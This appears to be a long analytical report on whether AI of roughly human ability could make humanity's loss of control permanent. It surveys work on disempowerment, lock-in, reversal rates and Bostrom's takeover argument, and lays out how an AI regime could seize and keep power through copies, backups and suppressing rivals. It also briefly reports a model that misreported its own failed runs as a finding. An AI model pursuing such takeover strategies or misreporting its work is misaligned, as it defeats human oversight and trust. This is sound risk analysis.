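# Whether humans could permanently lose control to AI without superintelligence

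## What losing control to AI means, and what counts as human-level

Losing control to artificial intelligence (AI) means that AI systems, rather than people, determine the direction of civilisation. People might still vote, spend and complain, but this would have little effect on the course of events. In the best-known version of this worry, a superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all domains, takes over, and people never regain control because nobody can outwit it. If the gap in ability between AI and humans is small, or opens only slowly, something else must explain why the loss would be permanent.

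Suppose that AI systems run most large firms, government ministries, and police and army units. Each system is about as good at its job as a skilled person, and organizations adopted them because they cost less and worked through the night. Later, a large majority of people want to run these institutions themselves again. The systems might refuse to step aside, or they might be willing, but food deliveries and payrolls would stop the same week because the people who once knew how to do the work have long since retired. If people could never get back in charge, they would have lost control permanently without superintelligence.

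### Power over people and power to act

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, a working paper from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, distinguishes two kinds of power. One party has *power over* another to the extent that it can get the other to do things it otherwise wouldn't. A basketball coach has this kind of power over a team, and the players are no worse off because they consent to it and benefit from it. Bales counts power over someone as a form of disempowerment, which he calls domination, only when it is illegitimate. *Power to* is the capacity to do a wide range of things, and it can come from money, factories or technology. Bales uses the term incapacitation for people losing the power to feed and house themselves, form friendships and build a decent life.

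He adds a third kind of loss, disenfranchisement, in which humanity as a species no longer influences the decisions that shape civilisation. Human influence counts under this definition whether it runs through a popular vote or the whims of one dictator. From here on, "disempowerment" without qualification means this third kind of loss, in which humanity loses the ability to meaningfully influence the direction of civilisation. It can happen while daily life goes well. In one of Bales's examples, humans keep most of the Earth's resources and flourish there, while AI systems take the rest of the galaxy and build a civilisation in which humans have no say.

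Bales points out that a common argument that humans will lose power to AI switches between the two kinds of power. Its first step is that AI systems with goals will tend to seek power because power helps with almost any goal, which concerns power to do things. Its second step, that whatever power one party gains another loses, holds only for power over others. When a researcher cures cancer, for example, the researcher becomes rich and everyone else becomes healthier. To repair the argument, one has to show either that AI systems would acquire power over people, or that their growing power to do things would hurt people in practice, for instance because they take land or raw materials that people need.

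Bales offers two motives for an AI system to want power over people: to use their labour, and to stop them from switching it off or building a rival. Both motives depend on how capable the system is. A weak system cannot dominate anyone, and a vastly superior one has little use for human workers and little to fear from human anger. Bales calls the range in between the Goldilocks zone, and doubts that it must exist. If it does, human-level AI plausibly falls within it, so on this argument the absence of superintelligence would not make people safer. It may even make disempowerment less likely to end, since Bales mentions in a footnote that a system might disempower people only while passing through the zone, and leave them alone once it became more capable.

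Other parts of Bales's analysis count against this view. Force is risky for an AI system when people control AIs of their own and can ally with some systems against others, so trade may serve it better. Bales also concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment require very strong assumptions, including that some AI systems will have goals covering long periods and vast resources. His list also includes the claim that such systems will be substantially more capable than humans at a range of relevant tasks, though he does not say that every claim on it has to hold. Still, anyone who argues that AIs of ordinary ability could permanently disempower humans cannot rely on superior capability, one of the usual supports for the argument, and needs something in its place, such as the AIs' numbers or the positions people have already handed over to them.

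### Who takes control, and how fast

A few humans could also use AI to seize power over everyone else. Bales distinguishes this from AI takeover, in which the AI systems themselves seize power. A dictator with an AI police force would disempower almost everyone, but humanity would keep some influence over civilisation in the narrow sense that one human had it. A ruler who delegates more and more to AI may become a figurehead, at which point control has passed to AI.

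Humans could lose control to AI in an afternoon or over several generations. Most writing on AI risk has dealt with sudden loss, through a coordinated betrayal or an unexpected jump in capability. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow loss, in which AI replaces people step by step in the economy, culture and the state, without any coordinated attempt to seize power.

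Their paper also distinguishes two depths of economic loss. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay well off or grow richer, but their share of influence shrinks. Wages fall towards zero as a share of output, and people live on capital income, redistribution or a basic income. Output grows quickly and the economy thrives by the usual measures, but more and more of its activity goes into computing infrastructure and other projects unrelated to what people want. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs in a nominally rich world because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials.

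Absolute and relative disempowerment would probably pose different obstacles to recovery. People in absolute disempowerment have strong reasons to want control back but few resources for regaining it. In relative disempowerment, people have money and time but may not see their loss of control as a problem.

### What counts as human-level

In this report, human-level AI means AI that can do roughly every task a capable person can, at similar or lower cost, without far exceeding the best humans across the board. Researchers often use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for something similar, though they disagree about how capable a system must be to qualify. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares several definitions. One is based on the ability to do most economically valuable work. Another, common in surveys of experts, requires a system to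 carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. A third, based on psychological testing, divides intelligence into ten domains, such as reasoning, memory and perception. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) sets AGI at roughly the level of the median human and reserves "superintelligence" for systems with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest, which leaves a wide range of ability between the two.

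*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human-level" has no clear reference point. People differ enormously in upbringing, schooling and access to tools, and each is competent only at the kinds of tasks their surroundings have prepared them for. The paper concludes that the phrase expresses a sociological comparison and cannot serve in a theoretical definition. That seems right, but a question about control calls for such a comparison, because what matters is whether existing people could outthink, replace or overpower existing AI systems.

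A harder difficulty is that AI ability does not rise evenly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls current capabilities "jagged" because systems do very well on difficult tests but fail at some basic tasks. As of December 2026, their strongest abilities are very advanced. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day.

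TheoPhysEval is a set of 50 unpublished physics problems, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the final answers right, at under three dollars a problem, according to findings quoted in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026). The model also does well outside academic subjects. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels in ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts the player into unfamiliar game-like environments.

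AI models seem to be worse than human researchers at judging research proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research on which experienced researchers held strong preferences, and asked models to pick the one the researchers preferred. The best model in August 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The estimate for human researchers was 77%. The set is small, and the experts could be wrong. But *IdeaTaste* (2026) found something similar with more than 90,000 AI-written proposals in four research areas. Experts compared proposals with papers that human researchers went on to publish, without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the human work in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success.

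AI does have some research judgment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested a different part of it than TASTE did. It fixed the research problem, let a model decide which experiments to run, and had a separate program write the code, so the score depended only on how well the model chose experiments and read the results. The best human expert on each task needed about 2.3 times as much computing time as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37). The tasks gave quick feedback and had answers that were easy to check. Together with the TASTE results, this suggests that models are strong when they can try something and see the result, but weaker when they have to tell a good idea from a bad one in advance.

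Ordinary office work shows the same unevenness. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and marked the output by Epoch's standards for employees. The best two models met 65% of the criteria on average, and all of that work would have needed revision if a human colleague had handed it in. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return any answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models under test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models in a later round, including these two newer ones, met the employee standard.

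Whether all this amounts to human-level AI depends on the standard. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answer yes. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asks whether AI is as good as most experts at most intellectual work done at a computer, and answers "almost". The definition above covers roughly every task a capable person can do, and AI does not meet it as of December 2026. But the same systems are already far better than most people in several fields, and *From AGI to ASI* reasonably infers that the first AI to reach human level in general will be superhuman at many things when it does. An AI with exactly the abilities of a skilled person, like the AIs in the scenario of the firms and ministries, will probably never exist.

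"Without superintelligence" therefore needs a definition that real systems could meet. Here it means that no AI in power greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all domains. An AI that stays below that threshold may still prove theorems no human could, work faster than people, run in many copies and improve from year to year. The threshold applies to each system separately. Ten million human-level AIs working together could do things no human organisation can, much as a large company can do more than its best employee, but calling the whole population a superintelligence would settle the question by definition. The definition is broad enough to allow an AI that is superhuman only at designing weapons. An argument that relies on an ability like that gets much of its strength from superhuman skill, even if the system falls short of superintelligence.

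### Why permanence matters

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted by Bales, defines an existential catastrophe as an event that would "permanently and drastically destroy" the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life for desirable development. Extinction is the clearest example. Kulveit and colleagues also count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe. They consider even the comfortable, relative kind an enormous loss of human potential, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards goals of its choosing.

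A loss of control that people reversed after forty years would fall outside the scope of this report. It might be one of the worst events in history, with a toll like that of a great war or famine, but later generations could again decide what to do with the world. The case for preventing it would rest mainly on the harm to those who lived through it. A permanent loss would also harm every later generation, so it matters a great deal whether AI of roughly human ability could make a loss of control permanent.

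But a permanent loss of control is not necessarily a catastrophe. Bostrom's wording concerns the potential of intelligent life and does not require humans to be in charge. If AIs held power forever and built an admirable civilisation, humanity would have permanently lost control, but people could still dispute whether anything had been destroyed. Bales allows that such an arrangement might even be just once AIs with moral status existed, but adds that this would not make it desirable to bring about beforehand.

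A loss of control can be dangerous even if people could in principle undo it. While it lasts, people who care about human survival no longer make the decisions that bear on it, and Bales counts this as one way disenfranchisement could raise the risk of extinction. Humans might then die out before they could regain control.

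## What it takes for a loss of control to be permanent

Writers on the long-run future usually call permanence *lock-in*. Only some of their definitions cover a ruler who could hand power back but never will.

Suppose a council of AI systems governs the world and could restore human government with a one-page order. The council doesn't want to issue that order, and nobody outside it can make it do so. If it still hasn't issued the order ten thousand years later, then by any ordinary standard humans have lost control for good.

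### Three definitions of lock-in

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord describes the loss of humanity's potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". He defines lock-in as key aspects of civilisation's future becoming "almost impossible to change". Whether the council fits this definition depends on whether we count the options of its subjects, who can do almost nothing, or those of the council itself, which could change everything in a minute.

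Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), reject Ord's definition because applying it requires saying which entities have which options, which is hard when someone has built an entity to dislike certain changes. An AI trained never to want to resign, for example, can resign in one sense but not in another. This is less of a problem when the question is about human control, since only humans' options matter. "Almost impossible for humans to change" describes the council's world well enough, but it leaves out a world in which humans could take back control and never want to.

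Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in in terms of uncertainty. A feature of the long-run future locks in at a certain time if it was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. An imaginary observer assigns these probabilities after watching millions of similar civilisations, but still treats things like the weather as random. Such an observer would know that councils of this kind never resign, so the council's takeover counts as lock-in. The definition also allows for partial stability, such as that of the council's rule, which is stable against everything except the council's own decisions.

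However, a fall in uncertainty is different from a long duration. If an AI takeover had been nearly certain for decades, little uncertainty would disappear on the day it happened, though the loss would be just as permanent. An event that made it certain that humans would regain control within a century, and keep it, would count as a lock-in under this definition. The three authors admit a different flaw: their definition treats a rash decision to freeze society the same as a thoughtful society that is open to argument but unlikely to change its mind.

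In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), William MacAskill objects to defining lock-in as a state that society cannot escape, because some of the central cases involve rulers who could change course but won't. He prefers to speak of *persistent path-dependence*, where an effect could easily have failed to occur, lasts in expectation for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes the expected value of the future.

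The council's rule lasts long enough, but it might fail MacAskill's other conditions. A loss of control is not path-dependent if it was bound to happen, or if it leaves the future as good as it would otherwise have been. Those conditions make sense for MacAskill, who wants to know where people today can improve the far future, but whether a loss of control is permanent depends only on how long it lasts.

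So a loss of control counts here as permanent if humans never regain control, for whatever reason. The loss would end if humans revolted successfully or if the AIs voluntarily handed control back. It would not end if one group of AIs overthrew another, so it can be permanent even if no AI regime lasts. A small concession would not end it either. Humans who won a veto over school curricula, for example, would still lack meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation. *What is lock-in?*, a survey of definitions written for the group Formation Research, similarly uses error bounds to allow for small changes, as when some bricks in the Great Wall of China move but it is still the same wall.

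### Why people might never take control back

People might never regain control because they can't, because doing so would cause too much harm, or because they don't want to. The council's subjects can't regain it. In the scenario of the firms and ministries, the AI systems might step aside if asked, but food deliveries would stop, so people might decide to put up with the systems. People whose families have lived under competent AI government for two centuries may find the idea of human ministers absurd.

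Ord divides lasting dystopias along similar lines, and *What is lock-in?* quotes his descriptions. In an *enforced* dystopia, a small group imposes a world on everyone else. In an *undesired* dystopia, people don't want the world they live in but cannot coordinate to change it. In a *desired* dystopia, people want their world, though it falls far short of what they could have had. The EA Forum's entry on dystopias distinguishes the three by whether some, none or most of the actors living under them desire them.

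These categories fit AI rule imperfectly. Ord sorts dystopias by who wants them, so he has no separate category for a world where everyone wants change and could agree on it, but nobody will accept the famine that would follow. An enforced dystopia normally has at least a few human supporters, but AIs could enforce a world that no human wants. If AI systems count as actors, most actors in that world might desire it.

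The three obstacles also combine. Unless the AI hands control back voluntarily, humans regain it in a given year only if enough of them want it, they accept what they would lose in the attempt, and the attempt succeeds. Suppose, for illustration, that the chances of these are 20%, 25% and 20%. Multiplying them gives 1% a year. Halving all three cuts the result to an eighth, so several moderate obstacles can make recovery as unlikely as one severe obstacle would. One obstacle can also replace another over time. For example, force might keep people from regaining control for fifty years, by which time nobody remembers how to run the power grid, and two generations later nobody wants control back.

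Someone could object that people who don't want control back haven't lost it. People who are happy with an AI government and know they could dismiss it tomorrow with little difficulty or loss do seem to have only delegated control. The objection is less convincing if the AI government itself made them content.

### The reversal rate

The *reversal rate* is the probability that humans regain control in a given year, by any means, if they have not already done so. If the rate is h in every year, the chance that a loss of control lasts at least n years is (1 − h)ⁿ.

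| Yearly chance of reversal | Half have ended after | Share lasting 1,000 years | Share lasting 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 years | practically none | practically none |
| 1% | 69 years | 0.004% | practically none |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 37% | practically none |
| 0.01% | 6,900 years | 90% | practically none |
| 0.0001% | 693,000 years | 99.9% | 37% |

If such regimes have a 1% chance of ending each year, half end within 69 years and about one in 23,000 lasts a thousand years. At any constant rate above zero, every regime eventually ends, but at one in a million a year, that would typically take longer than our species has existed.

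Small yearly rates are very hard to estimate. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) estimates the yearly chance that the world changes so much that historical trends no longer apply. Its range is 0.05% to 0.7%, with a middle value of 0.2%. At 0.2%, there is a 50% chance that the world still looks mostly like today in 350 years. The same 50% point comes after about 1,400 years at the low end of the range and about 100 years at the high end. The paper's main analysis assumes 2%, which puts it at about 35 years. Estimates of a reversal rate for AI regimes would be even less reliable, because nobody has ever observed such a regime.

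A loss of control has a real chance of lasting forever while humans survive if the reversal rates for all future years add up to a finite number and reversal is never certain in any single year. This requires the rate to fall towards zero fast enough. If the total grows without limit, every regime eventually ends.

A regime that has survived to year t could have a 1/(100 + t) chance of ending that year. It would seem to grow steadily more secure, as this rate falls from about 1% at the start to 0.5% after a century and 0.1% after nine centuries. Half of such regimes last at least a century, one in ten lasts at least nine centuries, and one in a hundred lasts at least 9,900 years, but none lasts forever, because the yearly rates add up to infinity. If the rate instead starts at 1% and halves every century, the yearly rates add up to only about 1.4, and just under a quarter of regimes never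 end.

All this assumes that humans are still around to regain control. Suppose that each year, people under AI rule have a constant 1% chance of regaining control and a 0.1% chance of dying out. In about one case in eleven, they would die out before regaining control, making the loss permanent. So a loss can be permanent even if the annual chance of regaining control never falls while humans survive.

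### Lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill describes how a regime with a weak hold on power could make it permanent. In his example, the leaders of a new world government will very probably stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to make it very likely that they will last another 20, and then use the 20 to secure the next 40. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. He has human leaders in mind, but a governing group of AIs could do the same.

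MacAskill gives no probabilities, so the numbers here are only illustrative. If the regime had a 20% chance of falling in its first term, and that chance halved with each new term (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), about 65% of such regimes would never fall (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on). Of the 35% that did fall, four fifths would fall in the first thirty years. If AI rule worked like this, humans would have their best chance of recovery early on, when the regime still looked fragile and waiting might seem reasonable.

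If the chance of falling stays at 20% in every term, every regime eventually falls, but this can take a very long time because each term is twice as long as the last. About 11% of regimes survive the first ten terms, which total 10,230 years, and about 2.5% last a million years.

The yearly reversal rate falls in both cases, but that alone is not enough for escape velocity. With a constant 20% risk per term, the yearly rate roughly halves each term, because the same risk is spread over twice as many years. In the case where 65% of regimes last forever, it drops to about a quarter of its previous value each term. A regime reaches escape velocity only if its total risk of reversal per term keeps falling, even though each term is twice as long as the last.

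Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give reasons to think a regime could build up stability in this way. It would not have to commit all the resources at the start, have all the necessary technology, or decide immediately what it wanted to preserve. They also note that if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will probably enter one eventually. If an AI regime has a 1% chance each year of losing power and a 1% chance of finding a way to keep it forever, about half of such regimes will never fall. AIs could therefore take over without a plan for permanent rule, as long as they stayed in power until they found one.

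Civilisation has always been in flux, but that does not rule out a permanent loss of control. MacAskill compares civilisation to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. The comparison does not show, however, that the reversal rate would fall fast enough to make the loss permanent. New inventions could help rebels as well as rulers, and a regime might be as likely to make a serious mistake in its ninth century as in its first.

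MacAskill expects sources of disruption to disappear, partly because civilisation will run out of major technologies to invent and partly because of "superintelligent planning capabilities". AIs of roughly human ability would lack such capabilities and might take a very long time to invent all those technologies. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume only roughly human-level AI and still think extreme stability would be feasible, mainly because institutions could store, copy and check the AIs that run them.

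### Events that cancel a difference

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney uses similar mathematics to examine longtermism, the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on how their actions might affect the very long-run future. He asks how long a difference made today could last. His model has two states of the world, one better than the other, and an action that makes the better state slightly more likely. The difference lasts until an *exogenous nullifying event*, which puts the world into one of the two states regardless of its previous state.

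In Tarsney's example, the better state is that an intelligent civilisation exists. A negative event is a catastrophe that destroys it, and a positive event is one that creates a civilisation where there was none, such as the evolution of another intelligent species. If the better state is human control, humans regaining control is a positive event, and humans later losing it is a negative one.

Tarsney calls the combined rate of both kinds of event r. The chance that neither kind has happened by time t is e^(−rt), the continuous form of the table's constant-rate arithmetic. To find an action's expected value for a civilisation that never leaves the solar system, he multiplies this chance by the yearly value of being in the better state, adds up the result over 500 million years, and multiplies the total by the change in probability that the action caused. When r is 1% a year, 99% of the expected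 value arrives within about 461 years. When r is 0.1% a year, that takes about 4,605 years.

The reversal rate covers only the positive events, in which humans regain control, and leaving out the events in which they lose it can matter a great deal. Suppose that humans who have lost control regain it at a rate of 0.1% a year, while humans who have kept control lose it at 1% a year. A loss would typically last for centuries. But the benefit of preventing one would fade at 1.1% a year and be half gone after 63 years, because people would probably have lost control later anyway. Preventing one very long loss of control thus does little for the far future unless people can keep control afterwards. Tarsney therefore asks for both *persistence*, meaning that the better state lasts, and *complement persistence*, meaning that the worse state would have lasted too.

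Tarsney keeps r constant, partly for simplicity and partly to avoid assumptions that favour longtermism. His model also starts a thousand years from now, by which time any especially dangerous period may be over. A constant rate rules out escape velocity by assumption, but he notes that uncertainty about r has much the same effect as a falling rate. Suppose an AI regime is equally likely to have an annual reversal rate of 1% or 0.01%. The expected rate is about 0.5% at first. If the regime is still there after 500 years, the chance that it is the stable kind has risen above 99%, and the expected rate has dropped below 0.02%.

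The regime in this example never became stronger. Its survival was only evidence of how strong it had been from the start, so evidence that old regimes are hard to remove does not show that regimes reach escape velocity. In both versions, the rate also stays constant and above zero, so the regime eventually falls.

Tarsney finds r the hardest quantity in his model to estimate. For the survival of civilisation, he is fairly confident that r is below 1% a year, but he cannot exclude values as low as one in a hundred billion billion. He suspects that r is higher for changes to institutions and values than for extinction, because such changes are easier to undo. This counts against permanent disempowerment, since a loss of control that leaves billions of people alive should also be easier to reverse than extinction. Anyone who thinks it would last as long has to explain what would keep people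 from reversing it.

### Whether a loss of several centuries would be bad enough

Three hundred years of AI rule would not count as lock-in by the usual standards. In *Weak point in most important century* on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky uses the term only for arrangements that last indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years. He counts change over decades, centuries or even millennia as "dynamism". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are interested in value lock-in that lasts at least millions of years.

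This distinction might not matter to the people living under AI rule. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* separates *endurable* disasters, which victims can recover from or cope with, from *terminal* ones, which kill them or irreversibly cripple their prospects, as a life sentence in prison does for one person. A loss of control lasting three centuries might be endurable for humanity but terminal, in this sense, for people who spent their whole lives under it. At about 130 million births a year, close to today's figure, roughly 40 billion people would be born during that time.

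A loss of control lasting several centuries is about as bad as a permanent one for anyone who cares mainly about the next few generations, but far less bad for someone who gives equal weight to every future year. Five hundred years is a millionth of the 500 million years that Tarsney allows for civilisation in the solar system. If each year without control is equally bad, a 1% chance of losing control for all 500 million years is ten thousand times worse in expectation than the certainty of losing it for 500.

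Even on this view, though, it hardly matters whether the chance of reversal is exactly zero. At a reversal rate of one in ten billion a year, about 95% of losses would last the whole 500 million years, which is almost as bad as a rate of zero. A rate of one in a million a year would be far less bad, but the average loss would still last a million years. Tarsney himself thinks there is some reason to be concerned with thousands or millions of years rather than billions or trillions. The claim to test is that AI of ordinary ability could keep the rate so low for so long that people would have little hope of regaining control for many thousands of years.

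People who regained control after three centuries would also have the advantage of knowing how their ancestors had lost it. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord points out that humanity usually learns by trial and error, and that an existential catastrophe leaves no chance to do better next time.

But humans might not regain everything. MacAskill argues that if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first could keep them indefinitely. If the AIs sent out spacecraft during their three centuries in power, humans might take back the Earth but have no say over the rest of the galaxy.

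## What superintelligence did in the original argument

The best-known argument for expecting a loss of control to be permanent comes from Nick Bostrom, who set it out most fully in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In his account, a superintelligent AI gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. It uses this lead to form a *singleton*, a world order with one effective decision-making agency at the highest level, and from then on the AI's goals determine the future.

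### From an intelligence explosion to a singleton

Bostrom does not number his steps, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some time after an AI reaches human level, it does most of the work of improving itself, and its ability climbs steeply to superintelligence.
2. If the climb is fast enough, the leading project finishes it well ahead of its rivals and gains a decisive strategic advantage.
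3. A superintelligence with this advantage would probably use it to form a singleton.
4. A singleton can stop any threat to its supremacy, so nobody can remove it.
5. A superintelligence could have almost any final goal, and most such goals would give it reasons to keep its power and to take resources that people need.
6. Humans would therefore lose control, and quite possibly die out, with no chance of recovery.

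For the first step, Bostrom models the rate at which an AI's intelligence grows as the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it further. In one example, the difficulty falls as the system gets smarter, and its ability doubles every 18 months while outsiders supply nearly all the effort. At the *crossover point*, the system contributes as much effort as everyone else combined, and its contribution keeps growing. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within 18 months of the crossover its ability has grown a thousandfold. Bostrom offers these figures only as an illustration and accepts that growth could be slow.

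For the second step, he looks at how far ahead the leaders were in past technology races. In six races between the superpowers, including those for the atomic bomb and the first satellite, the runner-up was one month to five years behind. A lead of that size would usually be enough if AI went from human level to superintelligence in a few weeks, and could be enough even if that took a year. Suppose a project needs nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence, and starts six months before its nearest rival. It will be superintelligent three months before the rival reaches the crossover.

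Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, doubts that anyone would get so far ahead without a rapid and unexpected jump in ability. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on the book, he points out that a team with a billion-dollar budget could become 10,000 times more productive and still account for only a modest share of world output. He also thinks others would be more likely to seize such a team's assets by force than to let it take theirs.

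The third step is about whether an AI would use its advantage. Bostrom suggests that the United States, the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, may have been able to impose a world order, but it did not try. (Commenters on Grace's post disagree about whether it could have succeeded, since the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany.) Bostrom thinks an AI might have fewer reasons to hold back. It might stake everything on a gamble, which governments rarely do. If it is a single unified agent, it also does not have to fear betrayal by fellow conspirators, as humans do. When 60 people out of 100 can seize power from the other 40, 35 of the 60 can then exclude the remaining 25.

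Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) makes the fourth step true by definition. By his definition, a singleton's powers include the ability to prevent any internal or external threats to its existence and supremacy. Showing that an AI has formed a singleton therefore requires showing that nobody can overthrow it, which is most of what the argument was meant to establish. Even then, he says only that a singleton *might* be perpetually stable, if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies allow it to prevent internal challenges. He does not make superintelligence a condition, and his examples of possible singletons include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a moral code that its followers enforce on everyone.

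Bostrom defends the fifth step in *The Superintelligent Will*, an article that preceded the book. Its *orthogonality thesis* holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. Its *instrumental convergence thesis* is the general form of the power-seeking argument that Bales examined, and covers survival and acquiring resources as well as seeking power. The second thesis applies only to agents intelligent enough to see what would be useful, but a person of ordinary ability can see that money and survival are useful.

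### Five jobs that make control permanent

To take control and keep it forever, an AI has to gain power, act as one agent, keep its goals fixed, suppress rivals and survive accidents. Bostrom's superintelligence does all five, but some of them depend more on its being software, or on the resources it controls, than on its intelligence.

| Job | How Bostrom's AI does it | What might do it at human level | Is superhuman intelligence necessary? |
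|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining power | Skills beyond those of the rest of civilisation combined | Large numbers of copies, or positions that people hand over | Probably, for a single system that starts with nothing |
| Acting as one agent | Parts with no competing aims | Copies that share a goal | No |
| Keeping goals fixed | A reason to protect its goals, and carefully checked copies | Saved versions to compare and restore | Probably not, except perhaps to design a more capable successor |
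| Suppressing rivals | A large technological lead | Control of weapons, computing and surveillance | Depends on the rivals |
| Surviving accidents | Caution, backups and settlements in space | Caution and backups | No |

Superior intelligence matters most for gaining power. Bostrom describes six "superpowers" that an AI could use to take over, including hacking, strategic planning and social manipulation. *Superintelligence 8*, another post for the reading group, explains that a skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. One AI with the abilities of a skilled person has none of these superpowers. A very large number of such AIs might together have one or two, and Bostrom suggests that a big enough population of human-like minds could dominate the economy while remaining poor at strategy.

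Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) adds that even an AI that easily beats the best individual workers might not beat the best human organisations, which would have the best technology and AI systems of their own. But a human-level AI doesn't need to beat those organisations if people put it in charge, as they do in the scenario of the firms and ministries.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, questions whether a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. Bostrom notes that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans command of the planet. Davis replies that the much larger increase that came before humans had no such effect. He suggests that a superintelligence might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse, rather than as a human is to a mouse. If he is right, even a superintelligence would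 need something besides intelligence to gain power, such as money or control of infrastructure, and a human-level AI could have those too.

An AI's ability to act as one agent has little to do with how intelligent it is. Bostrom observes that its parts need not have preferences of their own, so a competitor could not bribe them as it might bribe a company's disgruntled employees. He also discusses Carl Shulman's idea that groups of copied *emulations* (detailed computer simulations of human brains) might form "superorganisms" whose members would willingly sacrifice themselves for one another. These members could be minds of human ability. Copying alone would not be enough, because each copy of a selfish person would look after itself. The copies would need to want the same outcome, whichever of them benefits.

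An AI's ability to keep its goals fixed also depends mainly on its being software. An AI that wants its goals to succeed has a reason to protect them from change, and if they change anyway, operators or other AIs can restore a saved version. But in the book Bostrom gives reasons an agent might deliberately change its goals, including to become a more trustworthy partner in deals. That reason would matter much more to an AI among equals than to a singleton, so an AI regime that fails to suppress its rivals might also find it harder to keep its goals.

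How much intelligence it takes to suppress rivals depends on what the rivals can do. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes using a decisive strategic advantage gained through superintelligence to stop all other AI programmes by force. A regime run by human-level AI would lack that advantage. If people could still build a superintelligence in secret, the regime would have to keep finding and stopping such projects for as long as it wanted to rule. Surveillance would help, but Bostrom notes in *What is a Singleton?* that wider use of cryptography could make some kinds of centralised control harder.

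An AI regime mostly needs caution and spare copies to survive accidents. Bostrom remarks that killing nine tenths of a population of digital minds would hardly deter them if they could restore the dead from backups. However, the copying that unites a regime could also make it fragile, because backups don't protect against a flaw that all of them contain. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that systems built on a shared model can make the same errors in many places at once.

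### The wise-singleton sustainability threshold

Bostrom defines the *wise-singleton sustainability threshold* as the capabilities a patient singleton, alert to risks to its existence, would need to colonise and re-engineer a large part of the accessible universe if it faced no intelligent opposition. He thinks this threshold is low and that present-day humanity is already above it.

Bostrom reasons that such a singleton would have plenty of time. Natural events that could wipe out humanity are rare, so it could develop safe technologies first and postpone dangerous ones for as long as it liked. On this view, humanity lacks unity and wisdom. Bostrom even suggests that people passed the threshold in the Stone Age, because humans with stone axes and fire already had an excellent chance of surviving the twenty thousand years to the present. He admits that this is an odd way to put it, since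 nobody at the time could have formed a singleton.

If this is right, superintelligence seems to matter for gaining power but hardly at all for keeping it, so an AI of human ability that somehow came to rule the world could apparently stay in control.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the threshold assumes there is no intelligent opposition, which is much of what a human-level AI regime would have to achieve. People living under AI rule who want control back are intelligent opposition. Bostrom himself distinguishes an agent without competitors, which needs only some minimum of ability, from an agent with competitors, which needs to be strong *relative to them*. In his main takeover scenario, the AI may begin its open bid for power by killing everyone, after which the low threshold applies because no human opponents are left. A regime that leaves eight billion people alive would still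 have human opponents, so the low threshold would not apply to it.

The threshold also depends on AI systems acting as one. A hundred AI systems that run rival companies and armies do not form a singleton, even if together they have far more ability than humanity does today. They could use that ability to fight one another.

Surviving is also different from staying in power. Humans have lasted since the Stone Age, but no government or institution has. A population of AIs could likewise last for a million years while its values changed completely, and it might eventually let humans take part in government again. Bostrom also thinks a singleton above the threshold would almost certainly keep becoming more capable until it approached the limits of what is possible. So even if human ability is enough for a singleton to get started, much of its later security might come from technology far beyond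 ours.

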